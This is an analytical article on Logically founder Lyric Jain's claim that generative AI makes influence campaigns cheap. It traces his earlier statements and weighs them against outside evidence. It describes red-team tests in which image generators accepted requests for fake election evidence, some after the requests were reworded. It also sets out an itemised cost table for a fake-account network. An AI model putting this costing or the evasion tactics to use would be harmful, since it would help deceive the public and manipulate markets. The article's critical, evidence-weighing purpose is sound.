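# Lyric Jain on Generative AI and Disinformation

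## Lyric Jain, Logically and the disinformation problem before ChatGPT

Lyric Jain is an engineer who in 2017 founded Logically, a British company that began by checking facts for the public and now sells analysis of online discussion to governments and businesses. He argues that generative AI (models that produce text, images, audio or video from a user's instructions) has made disinformation campaigns cheap enough for almost anyone to run, and that they now target companies as well as elections. Jain sells protection against the danger he describes, so his claims should be checked against evidence from people who don't, and against what he said before ChatGPT. He had been giving interviews about false news for almost five years when OpenAI released the chatbot in November 2022, and in them he had already described some of what he now attributes to generative AI.

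### Terms and tools

Misinformation is false or misleading information, whether or not anyone means to deceive. Disinformation is misinformation spread deliberately to deceive or manipulate. The same text can stop being disinformation as it spreads, for example when someone forwards a seller's invented miracle cure in good faith. An influence operation is an organised, often covert effort to change what a target audience believes or does. It can use true stories as well as lies, such as when operators promote a true story from hundreds of accounts that hide who runs them. Many such accounts have invented owners. An invented owner is called a synthetic persona when an AI model supplies the picture, biography or posts.

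A large language model is a generative model that developers train on large amounts of text to predict the next word or word fragment. It responds to a user's instruction by predicting one fragment at a time. Within minutes, it can rewrite a claim in fifty different voices or translate it into another language, and nothing in the basic procedure checks whether the claim is true. Image generators learn from pictures paired with captions. Many start with random noise and remove it step by step until a picture matching the user's description remains. Related methods can produce a deepfake, which is realistic AI-made or AI-altered media showing a real person doing or saying something they did not. Developers train many of these tools to refuse certain requests, and Logically later tested this safeguard on image generators.

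### Why Jain started the company

Jain grew up in India, moved to Britain at 11 and at 16 started a business around a door lock he had designed, according to BusinessCloud, a British business news site. He studied engineering at Cambridge and spent a year at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where he designed Logically's first algorithm with help from faculty advisers.

His reasons for doing so differ a little between interviews. In early 2018 he told BusinessCloud that his original motive was the "echo chamber" he had seen during the debate over Brexit, Britain's 2016 vote to leave the European Union. *From WhatsApp to the World*, a 2023 Stanford case study by Henkel and Brown, describes him comparing Facebook feeds with two friends, one from Cambridge and one visiting from Spain, and finding that all three saw quite different things.

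Jain's grandmother read and believed a WhatsApp thread advising her to give up her cancer medication for unproven alternative treatments. "We probably lost her a bit earlier than we ought to ..." he told Tech Monitor in June 2021. The magazine dated this to early 2016. The Stanford case study begins two years earlier, with WhatsApp messages urging the same grandmother, then 86, to drink a special green juice to live longer. Both accounts can be true, and Jain told Henkel and Brown that "a series of strange events" led him to the company.

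The story involves strikingly little technology, given where his argument later went. It involved a messaging app and a frightened patient, but no fake video, and neither account mentions a foreign government or bots.

### What he blamed for false news

Jain's main complaint in 2018 was about how social media made money. He told BusinessCloud that platforms such as Facebook rewarded whatever drew clicks. Some of those who exploited this were propagandists, and he mentioned Russian political motives around the Brexit debate and the US election. Others were opportunists who didn't care which side a story helped: "they just want the clickbait." His remedy was to change the platforms' business model. His argument did not depend on how much a false story cost to produce.

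By 2021 he was also discussing private companies that take money to spread misinformation. The Trusted Web's *Misinformation Fighting Directory* quotes him on their growth and their increasingly sophisticated operations. In Mueller's *5 Q's for Lyric Jain, Founder and CEO of Logically*, an interview from around the same time, he said that organisations that had once worked as arms of nation states were moving into the private sector and running influence operations against particular brands or around companies' stock market flotations. He said the work had "a pretty low barrier to entry" and was probably more profitable than Logically's own.

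He was more specific in July 2022, four months before ChatGPT's release. In the BBC's *Firms 'going to war' against rivals on social media*, Jain said some of the world's largest retail brands were asking Logically for help against malicious rivals. The attackers used fake accounts to spread and amplify bad reviews, some real and some made up, or to exaggerate a competitor's poor quarter. He thought they were mostly foreign competitors of Western brands, usually emerging companies targeting established ones, though he didn't rule out Western firms. The BBC article names no attacker or victim, so these claims rest on Jain's word. Still, low barriers to entry and attacks on companies were both part of his argument before generative AI reached the general public.

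At that stage, Jain worried that deepfake detection was falling behind. He told Mueller that Logically did well with text but was "fairly limited" with images and had only basic tools for spotting deepfakes. Millions were going into better ways of making them, and less was going into detecting them. This was a fairly common worry at the time. Barack Obama suggested in a speech at Stanford in April 2022 that AI would soon make disinformation worse, and the German Marshall Fund (2022), an American policy institute, treated the speech as summarizing an emerging consensus.

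In March 2025, Jain told the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's inquiry *Social media, misinformation and harmful algorithms* (2025) that Russian operations in 2016 had relied on content farms, which initiated messages in several countries. Since 2020, by his account, they have very rarely originated anything. They amplify messages already circulating among a country's own citizens, which makes it hard to tell the foreign operation from ordinary participation. If that is right, the best-known state operators had largely stopped writing new messages more than two years before ChatGPT made writing them easier. They needed amplification, and a language model helps with that only if it makes fake accounts cheaper to run or more convincing.

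### Machines with people in charge

Logically's first design relied heavily on automation. In India Global Business' *Combatting fake news, Logically* (2018), Jain described a platform that gathered the biggest stories from more than 70,000 web domains and judged the credibility of the claims in each article, using an algorithm meant to detect logical fallacies and political bias. The result would be an "intelligent news feed". Checking for fallacies can still miss falsehoods, because an article can reason validly from an invented fact.

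By 2021 Logically checked claims in two stages, Jain told Tech Monitor. Software alone first assessed a claim's credibility by analysing its language and metadata (the information attached to a post, rather than its content), which gave fact-checkers some context. AI and a human fact-checker then assessed whether the claim was true, and the human made the final decision. Many of the claims came from users of Logically's app and browser extension, including messages that people in India had received on WhatsApp. Because WhatsApp encrypts messages, even the platform couldn't read them, so Logically relied on recipients to pass them on. It aimed to complete a fact-check within an hour, before a rumour spread widely.

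Jain wanted to automate much more of it. He hoped to collect up to a billion facts within a year, so that software could handle as many claims as possible on its own and people could focus on the complex ones. Covid-19 showed why that was hard. Logically's system initially classed anything about the disease as a conspiracy theory, because nothing in its training resembled a pandemic. The team adjusted the algorithm to rely more on recent news. Jain said the system was still weaker on specialised subjects such as financial markets, although Logically would later offer to protect share prices.

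He objected more firmly to automating the response to what the software found, telling Mueller that this would be "fairly irresponsible" and that not every piece of misinformation or hateful content needs to be removed. In 2022 the company's software was scanning more than 20 million posts a day, the BBC reported, and staff reviewed the suspicious ones before asking platforms to act. The platforms then decided whether to remove a post, an account or neither. Antony Cousins, who ran the rival firm Factmata, took the opposite view and told the BBC that putting people between the AI and its results risked adding human biases.

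Neither approach addresses an objection that Sandra Wachter, an AI researcher at Oxford, raised in the same article. Software can help remove false information only if people agree on what is false and should be removed, and they are nowhere near agreeing. Even human readers have trouble judging jokes and opinions. Sam Woolley, a propaganda researcher at the University of Texas at Austin, doubted the technology itself, telling Tech Monitor that it was "a tall order" for a program to identify false articles correctly more often than not. Many propagandists he had interviewed told him they were often trying to manipulate the platforms' algorithms more than the readers. Jain had a similar concern about his own tools, and kept their code secret so that nobody could exploit it.

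### From a free app to government contracts

For the first few years Logically was mainly a research project with a consumer product attached. Jain put in his own savings and money from a family business, Eliza Tinsley, according to Joseph (2021), who assessed the company's fact-checking unit for the International Fact-Checking Network, which accredits such organisations. The app came out in 2019 and the browser extension in 2020. People used them in a crisis and then left, and they wouldn't pay. Henkel and Brown report hundreds of thousands of daily users early in the pandemic and a quarter of a million drawn in by the US presidential debates of 2020. Those numbers are hard to reconcile with what Jain told The Trusted Web in 2021, which was that the two products together had about 200,000 downloads.

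So Logically turned to institutions. It had already worked with police in the Indian state of Maharashtra on regional elections in 2019, and in March 2021 it launched Logically Intelligence, a platform for governments that identified false claims and helped users respond to them. That year it also became an official fact-checking partner in Britain for TikTok, Facebook and Instagram. By mid-2022 it had 175 employees, and its main customers were the British, American and Indian governments. Amazon's Alexa Fund and the private equity firm Vitruvian Partners invested that year, and by 2023 the company had raised about $37 million. In April 2023 it moved its work for platforms into a unit called Logically Facts to keep it separate from its work for governments.

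Jain refused to work for political organisations, saying that Logically could end up "used as someone else's pawn". He hoped it would assess information neutrally, as Moody's assesses debt. Critics thought its government work had already compromised its neutrality. In *British AI Firm Helped Censor Activists and Journalists*, Fang (2024) reported that British departments had given Logically contracts worth £2.5 million, and that the company had logged lawful criticism of pandemic policy in its disinformation reports, including comments on vaccine passports by the campaigner Silkie Carlo. One report listed a tweet by a research fellow at the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine who had publicly criticised policies for the mass vaccination of children. Logically did not respond to Fang's requests for comment, but officials in Oregon, who had hired the company for the 2022 midterm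 elections, said they had "no authority, ability, or desire to censor speech". Jain told MPs in 2025 that free expression should be stringently protected for people but not for bots.

### Insolvency and sale

Logically's work for platforms was collapsing by the time he gave that evidence. In January 2025 Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, had announced that it would replace independent fact-checkers with notes written by users. Logically laid off around 40 people early that year, a fifth of a workforce that had once numbered 200, according to BeBeez. In March Jain told the committee that Logically would go on working with Meta "through this year". He saw some good in the users' notes because they were cheap and drew on local knowledge, but he wanted professionals to handle the most dangerous claims and asked for a law requiring platforms to have a programme of that kind.

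By July both Meta and TikTok had dropped Logically for "commercial reasons", according to UKTN's *AI fact-checker Logically sold off in administration deal* (2025). The company went into administration, a British insolvency procedure, through a pre-pack, in which the sale of the business is arranged before the insolvency begins. Kreatur Ltd, run by Ashwin Kumaraswamy, a former Logically director and early investor, bought the technology, the brand and the main assets. A spokesperson told UKTN that the deal saved more than 50 full-time jobs, but Kreatur put the number at more than 40, according to Sifted's *Fact-checker Logically files for administration after losing TikTok and Meta contracts* (2025).

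Accounts of the cause differ. West's opinion piece *The decline of the fact checkers is something to celebrate*, which welcomed the collapse, said former employees blamed strategic errors. An unnamed source told the Times of India that fact-checking for platforms had never been an attractive business and that Logically was already winding it down. BusinessCloud repeated these remarks.

Jain discusses the changing market in Net Influencer's *How Logically AI Is Turning Narrative Intelligence Into A Decision Layer*, an undated interview that looks back on 2025 and so probably followed the sale. He says some platforms cut their trust and safety budgets by more than half, which the article presents as part of the background to Logically's turn towards business customers. He still speaks for the company and sets out its plans, but the article calls him only its founder, and neither he nor the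 interviewer mentions the insolvency. Logically's own website has listed him as chief executive, on a page that appears to date from around 2024 because it mentions seven years' work. He evidently still represents the business in public, though his formal title under Kreatur is less certain. The product he describes sorts online messages into what Logically calls narratives, clusters that push the same story or claim, and simulates how different responses to them might play out. He says truth is "just one dimension" of what customers now want to know.

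## Jain's argument that AI makes influence campaigns cheap

Jain makes the argument most fully in an interview with David Adler of Net Influencer, probably published in late 2025 or 2026. Net Influencer covers influencer marketing, and Jain talks mainly about brands and share prices.

### From cheaper messages to attacks on companies

Adler reports Jain's view that generative AI made narratives cheaper both to produce and to amplify. Someone running a covert campaign has to write messages, adapt them for different audiences, invent people to post them and keep those people active long enough to look real. A language model can now do much of the writing, and an image generator can generate their profile pictures. "Anyone could create these campaigns for as little as $1,000", Jain says. He says that amount is enough to do significant damage to a company's brand or share price.

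Cheaper campaigns could attract people who would never have hired a propaganda firm. Jain doesn't give this example, but suppose a trader borrows $50,000 of a company's shares, sells them, and runs a campaign to lower their price before buying them back. If the price falls by 2%, the trader makes $1,000, which covers the cost of Jain's cheapest campaign. If the campaign cost $100,000, the trader would lose money even if the shares became worthless.

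Adler says platforms' spending on content moderation grew steadily from 2016 to 2023 and then fell, and Jain says some platforms more than halved their trust and safety budgets. Fake accounts should survive longer with fewer staff looking for them, so the same $1,000 should buy more exposure.

Companies make attractive targets in these conditions because anyone can trade on a share price the same day, while elections happen only every few years and changed votes are hard to profit from. Companies also already had less protection. In 2022 Jain told the BBC that platforms typically took two hours to remove posts attacking a company, but only minutes to remove threats of violence or posts likely to do "greater societal harm".

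Jain was describing corporate smear campaigns before ChatGPT was released. His argument is most defensible as a claim that AI lets amateurs run campaigns that professionals were already running.

### How much of this Jain supports

Jain doesn't say how many accounts the $1,000 pays for, how long they run, or whether it includes the operator's own time. He also gives no earlier price for comparison, so the figure alone can't show that costs have fallen. Around 2021 he had already told Mueller that the barrier to entry was low.

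Jain bases his claim that more people now run such campaigns on what Logically has seen. "We started seeing pump-and-dump schemes", he says, along with coordinated attacks on listed companies. In a pump-and-dump scheme, a type of fraud much older than the internet, fraudsters buy shares, talk up the price and sell to the people they have persuaded. Jain gives no dates or case counts, and a firm that starts working for listed companies will see more attacks on them whether or not the total is rising.

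Jain's claim about the platforms is better supported, since Logically itself lost its contracts with Meta and TikTok. But a platform can stop paying fact-checkers, who judge claims, and still keep the staff who remove networks of fake accounts. Jain doesn't name the platforms that halved their budgets or say which work stopped. He also doesn't give a recent removal time to compare with the two hours he mentioned in 2022.

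The timing also weakens Jain's argument. In July 2022 he told the BBC that an "era of disinformation" aimed at business rivals seemed about to begin, with some companies already copying the methods of Russian and Chinese state operations. ChatGPT came out four months later, and according to Adler, moderation budgets were still growing. Cheap chatbots and weaker moderation can hardly have started the attacks on companies. They may have made the attacks more common, but Jain would need figures from before and after these changes to show that.

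In its sales document *Brand Protection*, Logically tells customers that false narratives "don't need scale to cause harm" if they reach the right audience at the right moment. Its example is a fake press release, which one person can write without AI. If the worst damage happens this way, the ability to produce thousands of messages matters less than Jain suggests. Low costs could still matter by letting attackers keep trying until one story succeeds.

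### Two million messages in a day

Jain gives one detailed example, about a listed cybersecurity company, which he doesn't name, that suffered a major outage. More than two million negative messages appeared online within 24 hours, or about 23 a second. Logically judged some 200,000 of them harmful and reduced those to 37 narratives and "instances of coordinated or authentic behavior". "Authentic" is presumably a slip for "inauthentic", since "coordinated inauthentic behaviour" is the usual term for accounts that act together while hiding who runs them or that they are linked.

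Some of the narratives came from customers with real grievances. Others, according to Jain, were artificially amplified to push down the share price. He thought the company should be open with its customers and avoid overreacting to the bots, programs that operate accounts automatically.

Software for grouping messages usually turns each one into a list of numbers, so that messages with similar meanings get similar numbers, and then groups the messages whose numbers are close. If each of the 200,000 messages belonged to one of the 37 narratives, the average narrative contained about 5,400 messages. A communications team can't read 200,000 messages in a day, but it can read 37 summaries and decide which narratives deserve an answer. The example is a persuasive argument for sorting messages before responding to them.

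The case is much weaker evidence about generative AI, which doesn't appear in it. Adler uses "synthetic" to cover coordinated bot activity in general, and bots were reposting other people's messages long before language models could write new ones. If the linked accounts had posted thousands of differently worded complaints, or used profile pictures from an image generator, that would suggest newer tools, but Jain mentions nothing like this. The outage had already produced plenty of real complaints to repeat, so the attackers would have gained little by generating new ones. This fits Jain's evidence to MPs that Russian operations now mostly amplify existing messages.

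Jain also doesn't say how many of the 37 narratives were artificial, who was behind them, how Logically established that the aim was to move the share price, or what happened to the price. Investors had a good reason to sell anyway because the company's service had failed, so measuring the bots' effect would mean estimating how far the price would have fallen without them. The term "harmful" is also unclear, because an accurate complaint from a large customer could cost the company more than a thousand fake ones.

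The incident may also appear in Logically's *Case Study* (2024), which concerns an outage at an unnamed "leading brand", though nothing in the two accounts confirms that they describe the same company. Logically sells help with outages, and on its sales page it offers to identify who is amplifying a disruption "and whether they're human".

### What changed between 2022 and the interview

In comments to the BBC in July 2022, Jain blamed unscrupulous competitors for attacks on companies. He mentioned AI only as something Logically used to find the attacks.

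When the company set up its fact-checking unit the following April, five months after ChatGPT's release, Logically Facts quoted him saying that the risk of online harms "has continued to grow in size" since he founded Logically. He gave this as a reason for faster and more trustworthy fact-checking. In the Stanford case study published that year, he told Henkel and Brown that Logically helped platforms and governments, and that the "bigger opportunity" was to help regulators hold platforms accountable. He didn't mention companies under attack in that description.

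Logically's staff were more explicit about generative AI. In the summer of 2023 the company tested whether three image generators would produce pictures supporting false stories about elections. Kyle Walter, its head of research, was fairly cautious when he discussed the results in Logically's *New Research Reveals Scale of Threat Posed by AI-generated Images*. He said the risks of generative AI had been much discussed but "we're still trying to quantify it", particularly for elections. An undated election report by Logically, which cites coverage of Turkey's 2023 vote, went further and predicted greater risks to future elections from generative AI that can combine text, images and other media.

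Jain's main public statement of 2024 came in August, when Logically bought the Spanish AI company Insikt AI. In Logically's announcement, he said the purchase would help protect customers against "increasingly sophisticated adversaries", but he didn't say that AI had made them sophisticated. The phrase also suggests a different kind of attacker from the "anyone" with $1,000 in his later interview, although experts and amateurs can both be active.

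Ten days after the purchase, Insikt's co-founder Jennifer Woodard came closer to the later argument in the Infosys Knowledge Institute podcast *AI, Election Interference, Disinformation and Media Literacy with Insikt AI's Jennifer Woodard* (2024). According to the podcast's summary, she said that disinformation tactics had stayed much the same while AI had increased their scale and sophistication. She was joining Logically as vice president of AI, so her view is evidence of thinking inside the company. For 2023 and 2024, the argument about generative AI comes from company publications and staff comments like these, which don't show when Jain himself adopted it. He may have been making it in talks at the time.

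In his statements, the cause Jain stresses has changed. In 2018 he stressed platforms that rewarded clicks, and in 2022 he stressed competitors imitating states. By the time he spoke to Net Influencer, he was stressing the low price of a campaign. The targets he described changed less, because he had been talking about attacks on brands since about 2021.

### Detecting, grouping and simulating

Jain proposes countering these campaigns with more AI. Logically's software scans posts, news and a customer's internal information for signs of trouble, then groups the messages into narratives and simulates possible responses.

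Insikt, founded in Barcelona in 2016, strengthened the detection stage. It specialised in social network analysis, which examines the relationships between accounts. An analyst can represent accounts as points and their interactions as lines, then look for groups that are unusually tightly connected or repeatedly promote the same material. Tech.eu's *Logically acquires Insikt AI to boost intelligence operations* describes customers using Insikt's technology to reveal hidden links and networks. Logically planned to build the technology into its main platform and particularly valued Insikt's experience with terrorism and extremism.

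If Jain is right about generative AI, network analysis would become more valuable as text gets cheaper to produce. Detectors that look for copied text become less useful once a model can reword every post. The accounts still have to follow, repost or reply to one another to amplify a message, and those connections can expose them. Neither Jain nor Woodard made this argument in the announcement.

The simulation stage is newer and harder to assess. Jain told Net Influencer that customers can compare communication strategies, including approaches to influencers. He said the software runs thousands of possibilities to indicate which outcomes are more likely. It draws on historical patterns and signals about behaviour. Jain said the company does not claim to have built "a future-predicting machine".

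Even that modest claim is difficult to check, because a company in a crisis chooses one response and never learns what the others would have done. Logically could still compare its probabilities with what happened over many cases. If it gives each of a set of outcomes a 70% chance, about 70% of them should happen. Jain says customers get a confidence level and an audit trail, which would make such a comparison possible, but he offers no results from one.

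He sees discipline as the main benefit. In his experience organisations either underestimate a threat and respond too late, or overreact to something that would have passed. A newer product, PRISMα, puts Logically's AI agents into programs that staff already use, such as Slack and Gmail, so that people without specialist training can consult them. His remedy in 2018 was very different: he wanted platforms to change how they made money. If platforms had stopped rewarding false stories, Logically would have had less to do. Customers now pay for a subscription and manage the problem themselves. Jain still supports some public remedies, and has asked MPs for a law on fact-checking.

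### The seller's interest

After its image test, Logically recommended stricter moderation by the generators' developers, more action by social media companies, and tools for spotting coordinated behaviour. By July 2023, The Next Web's *Generative AI could undermine upcoming elections in US and India, startup warns* (2023) had pointed out the conflict of interest: "Cynics may note that Logically could benefit from these measures."

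Logically has offered products that address these threats. Its *Generative AI* offers developers software for filtering users' requests, and tests that compare their models' harmful output with that of competitors. The company can therefore sell safeguards while publishing warnings about weak ones. *Enterprise Risk* offers businesses protection against market manipulation, AI-generated content and people impersonating their executives. Logically also helps marketing teams, in its words, "craft targeted campaigns", so it works on persuasion as well as on defending against it.

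A more pointed version of the objection is that Jain's account of the threat changed with Logically's customers. He emphasised governments and regulators while they were its best prospects, then companies after it lost Meta and TikTok and went through insolvency. The dates only partly support this. His first warnings about attacks on brands came while the company was still building its government business, so he didn't invent the threat to replace the lost contracts. But retail brands were approaching him by mid-2022, so he could see a market there.

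Logically still serves its older customers. Its page of facts for chatbots, *For AI Systems*, lists national security teams and government agencies ahead of corporate risk groups. Some of the change in Jain's emphasis probably reflects his audience. MPs wanted to know about foreign operations and social media, while a marketing publication had more reason to ask about brands.

A firm like Logically sees attacks that outsiders don't. A company whose share price has just fallen has little reason to publicise the bots that may have contributed, and platforms hold much of the account data. A contractor working for several victims might recognise the same network attacking two of them, which academic researchers would struggle to do from public posts alone. Jain's experience is therefore evidence that such attacks happen, but poor evidence of how common they are, because companies hire Logically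 when they already suspect a problem.

In Blackbird.AI's *Webinar* on its 2026 survey, the rival firm's chief executive, Wasim Khaled, also said that AI had lowered the cost of influence campaigns. Close to 60% of the organisations surveyed said narrative attacks had affected them, and fewer than 20% of leaders were strongly confident that they could detect one. But Blackbird.AI sells detection too, and respondents who work in security and communications may count ordinary bad publicity as an attack.

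Graphika, another company that investigates online networks, provides more useful evidence because it comes with published cases. In *Cheap Tricks*, Sadek and Fulde-Hardy (2025) found that AI had increased the speed and scale at which influence campaigns produce material, which supports the first step of Jain's argument. They also write that researchers had expected AI to make the campaigns better and more deceptive, but their subtitle refers to "AI slop", a term for low-quality machine-made content.

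Jain could answer much of the objection in the same way without identifying a client. For the outage, it would help to know how many accounts were linked, on what evidence, and how many of the 200,000 harmful messages they posted.

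## How easily AI tools produce false evidence and fake identities

Jain begins by claiming that convincing falsehoods have become easy to make. Logically's July 2023 test of election pictures addresses part of that claim. Kyle Walter wrote the study, so its findings are Logically's, not Jain's.

### Logically's test of image generators

The false stories in the test included a stolen election in the United States, migrants "flooding" into Britain and political parties hacking voting machines in India. Logically reported that Midjourney, DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion together carried out more than 85% of the test requests instead of refusing them. All three tools accepted 20 of the 22 stories about US elections (91%) at the first attempt, according to The Next Web.

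Midjourney and DALL-E 2 refused to show the financier George Soros, the politician Nancy Pelosi or the announcement of a new pandemic, while Stable Diffusion refused nothing. A filter can look for famous names fairly easily, but it has more trouble with a picture of someone carrying ballots, because election workers do that every day and the picture is misleading only with a false caption. Walter said in VOA's *Image-Based AI Tools Can Help Sow Mistrust in Elections, Report Finds* that the tools had "a major blind spot" for fake evidence. He wanted the companies to moderate only stories that could do real harm. None of the three companies replied to VOA.

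Most of the pictures were far from photorealistic. Midjourney made the best ones and also had the strictest moderation. Logically argued that even crude pictures could be misused, but the test only covered making them.

When Logically repeated the test in October 2023, the tools still accepted over 74% of the requests, and the pictures were much better. Logically published this result in May 2024 in *Understanding the Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Disinformation*, a report commissioned by New Zealand's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet. The report gives the July rate as 90%, without explaining why the original announcement said "more than 85%". Both can be true, and 90% may be the US result, rounded. By either figure, the tools rejected more requests in October than in July, but the fakes they produced were more useful.

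### A stricter test

In March 2024 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that campaigns against online abuse and falsehoods, reported a much lower rate. Its researchers tried 40 requests about that year's US presidential election on each of four tools, and 41% of the 160 runs produced election disinformation.

This doesn't mean the tools had become twice as safe, because the two organisations used different requests, mostly different tools and different ways of counting. Logically counted every request that a tool carried out, however bad the picture. The Center counted a run only if the picture matched the request and at least two of three researchers found it realistic and potentially misleading, which lowered its rate. But its researchers could reword a request and try again, which raised the rate.

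DreamStudio, from the makers of Stable Diffusion, looks safe or unsafe depending on the method of testing. It produced misleading pictures in only 35% of runs because many of its pictures contained obvious errors, and this made it the second-safest of the four tools by the Center's measure. But it rarely refused a request, so it would have looked very unsafe by Logically's measure. A better image model with the same filter would have produced misleading pictures far more often.

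The two tests gave more similar results on which requests get through. In the Center's test, 59% of runs about voting produced misleading pictures, compared with about 24% of runs about the candidates. ChatGPT Plus and Microsoft's Image Creator blocked every picture of a candidate. Midjourney did worst overall, producing misleading pictures in 65% of runs, and later promised to block pictures of Joe Biden and Donald Trump. In the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Fake Image Factories II*, a follow-up from the same year, Midjourney still produced misleading pictures of them in 50% of tests.

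Neither organisation measured how many people would see such pictures or believe them. Reach depends heavily on who posts a picture. The Center followed a fake photograph of Trump at a cookout, which apparently began with a parody account with nearly 143,000 followers, and found copies without a fact-check that had up to 369,500 views. Fake pictures also aren't always meant to be believed. In Kenya in 2024, an influence operation used AI-made pictures of protesters with Russian flags to discredit protests. Its makers do not seem to have intended the pictures to pass as real, according to *The evolving role of AI-generated media in shaping disinformation campaigns*, a 2025 study by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab.

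### Images, video and voice by 2026

Some safeguards seem to have improved after these tests. Michigan Public (2024) reported that in August 2024 ChatGPT Plus refused to make a picture of ballot-box stuffing, although it had failed 55% of the Center's voting tests that February. One refusal is weak evidence of improvement, and other companies' tools remained permissive.

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested Google's image generator Nano Banana Pro with 30 false claims that had spread in October and November 2025. The generator made pictures for all 30 at the first attempt. One showed people tampering with a ballot drop box in Arizona. Logically had obtained similar pictures from all three tools it tested in 2023. Google adds a visible watermark and a hidden one that software can detect. NewsGuard found the visible one easy to remove, and people who see a picture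 online may not have the software to detect the hidden one.

Chatbots now seem to handle false election claims better than image generators do. A 2026 study by the Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute, found that the main chatbots rejected such claims while the same companies' image generators produced fake evidence for them. These findings come from a summary, AInauten's *Chatbots argue against election conspiracy theories, then willingly illustrate them*, which warns that details of the method still need checking. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), updated two weeks before the US midterm elections, describes putting official voting information into ChatGPT. That helps people who ask how to vote but doesn't stop anyone from making a fake photograph.

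Refusals by these services also don't stop people who download a model and run it themselves. In its New Zealand report, Logically cited an experimental system from August 2023 that cost $400 to develop and used language models to produce "counter-disinformation" automatically. Logically warned that others could adapt the approach for disinformation.

AI video has changed quickly. In May 2024, Logically judged that lifelike movement was still difficult to produce in wholly AI-made video, and OpenAI's video generator, Sora, was open only to a limited group of professionals. *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts, 2026), which reports an experiment for the NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence in Latvia, found that by late 2025 €10 could buy hundreds of AI videos or thousands of images. The experiment measured price and didn't test whether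 viewers thought the videos were real.

According to Logically, AI-generated audio was less advanced than images or text but harder for an untrained person to detect. The company described a fake recording that circulated in Slovakia during the 48-hour campaign silence before an election, when its targets couldn't respond directly. It also said that some systems could copy a voice from a minute of speech, citing a 2017 news article. The basic ability therefore predates ChatGPT by five years, and later changes were mainly in quality and access. NewsGuard's test covered only images, so it doesn't show how often current voice tools refuse to imitate a politician.

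### Faces for invented people

Synthetic personas also predate ChatGPT. From 2019, the website This Person Does Not Exist showed visitors a new AI-made face each time they refreshed the page. It used a generative adversarial network, in which one model makes pictures and another compares them with real ones until the first produces a picture that passes as real. Operators of fake accounts used the site widely. But they couldn't choose what the person looked like, and mismatched glasses or garbled backgrounds often showed that the pictures were fake.

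Newer image generators let an operator specify a person's age, clothes and surroundings. DFRLab found such portraits on more than 100 accounts in a 2024 campaign aimed at Americans and Canadians. Meta and OpenAI attributed the campaign to STOIC, an Israeli marketing firm, and news organisations reported that an Israeli ministry had paid for it. The portraits looked normal from a distance, but some had malformed hands, and slightly different versions of the same man appeared on several accounts. In another campaign, which promoted a pro-Russian party in Moldova, operators left DALL-E 2's watermark on their profile pictures. These operators evidently preferred speed to quality, and their repetition helped researchers link the accounts.

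Fake accounts also converse more like people than they used to, according to Cyabra, a company that sells fake-account detection. For the NATO centre's report, it compared older bots with accounts from 2024 and 2025. The older bots mostly promoted each other, while the newer accounts interact less among themselves and reply to journalists and influencers in the tone of the conversation. Less interaction among fake accounts would weaken the network analysis that Logically acquired with Insikt. Cyabra judged 22% of 3,622 profiles discussing Russian drones over Poland in September 2025 to be fake, but its own analysts checked that result.

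### What $1,000 buys

Published prices allow a rough check of Jain's figure. *Digital Yard Signs*, a Clemson University report, describes a network of at least 686 AI-run accounts that tried to influence the 2024 US election. The network produced over 130,000 posts. Suppose an operator wants a network of about that size, with 700 accounts and 130,000 posts.

Generating the material costs very little. Assuming each post takes 200 word fragments, including the instruction and the reply, and the model costs $2 per million fragments, the text costs $52. Prices vary widely between models. Spending €10 each on images and video adds about $24, assuming a euro is worth $1.20.

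Accounts cost more because most platforms send a code to a phone number before they open an account. Sellers with large banks of SIM cards will receive the code for a fee. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (Dek, Kyrychenko and colleagues, 2025) tracks these fees for more than 500 platforms in 197 countries. In the year to July 2025, the average fee was $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in Britain and $4.93 in Japan, according to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*. When the researchers tried to verify American Facebook accounts, over 90% of attempts worked with one large seller but only 21% with another. At a 90% success rate, verifying 700 accounts would take about 778 attempts.

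Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues paid €130 to run advertisements from fake accounts and €121 for 17,442 fake comments on those advertisements. The ads received 206,234 views.

| Item | Quantity | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 130,000 short posts | $52 |
| Images and video | Thousands of images, hundreds of videos | $24 |
| Phone verification | 700 working US accounts | $202 |
| Advertisements | 206,000 views | $156 |
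| Fake comments | 17,400 | $145 |
| **Total** | | **$579** |

The remaining $421 would have to cover replacement accounts, scheduling software and internet connections that hide the accounts' common origin. This budget includes nothing for the operator's time. That is more realistic than it sounds, because the NATO centre's researchers built a system that, once set up, wrote, illustrated and published posts without human help on every platform they tested.

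The total depends on the quality of the accounts. If the seller whose verifications worked 21% of the time didn't refund failed attempts, the same 700 accounts would cost $867, and the total would reach $1,244. The reliable seller may also charge more than the average, since physical SIM cards cost more than virtual numbers. Verifying 700 WhatsApp accounts, at a worldwide average of $1.02 each, would cost over $700 even if every attempt worked. But an operator can use Facebook accounts registered in a cheaper country, and the NATO centre found ready-made X accounts for little more than one euro cent each.

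Jain's $1,000 is therefore a plausible price for putting a campaign of several hundred accounts online. That doesn't mean the campaign would move a share price, and many of the views and comments it bought could be worthless.

AI-made material accounts for only $76 of the $579. The operator spends the rest in markets that were already cheap before ChatGPT. A 2022 study co-written by Dek found that about €10 bought 90,000 fake views or 200 fake comments. AI mainly saves labour. If a person needed a minute to write each of the 130,000 posts, the work would take nearly 2,200 hours and cost almost $11,000 even at $5 an hour. Jain is right about falling costs for a campaign that needs this much original writing, but a campaign that reposts other people's complaints, as in his outage example, saves far less.

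The NATO centre's results fit less well with the other half of Jain's explanation, that platforms have cut back on moderation. In the 2025 experiment, platforms removed an average of 50.4% of the identified fake accounts within five weeks, up from about 13% in 2024. Without the Russian network VKontakte, which removed 96%, and the newly added Bluesky, the average was still about 40%. Fake accounts also cost more than before on every platform with earlier prices to compare. Platforms may have cut staff while improving their automated detection, and the improvement was uneven. X removed 82% of the fake accounts, Instagram 22% and TikTok only 4%.

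## Whether cheaper falsehoods do more harm

A $1,000 campaign does no damage until people notice its fake accounts' posts and act on them. Jain moves quickly from the price of a campaign to the harm it can do. Some researchers agree with him about the price but doubt that such campaigns do much harm.

### Attention and persuasion

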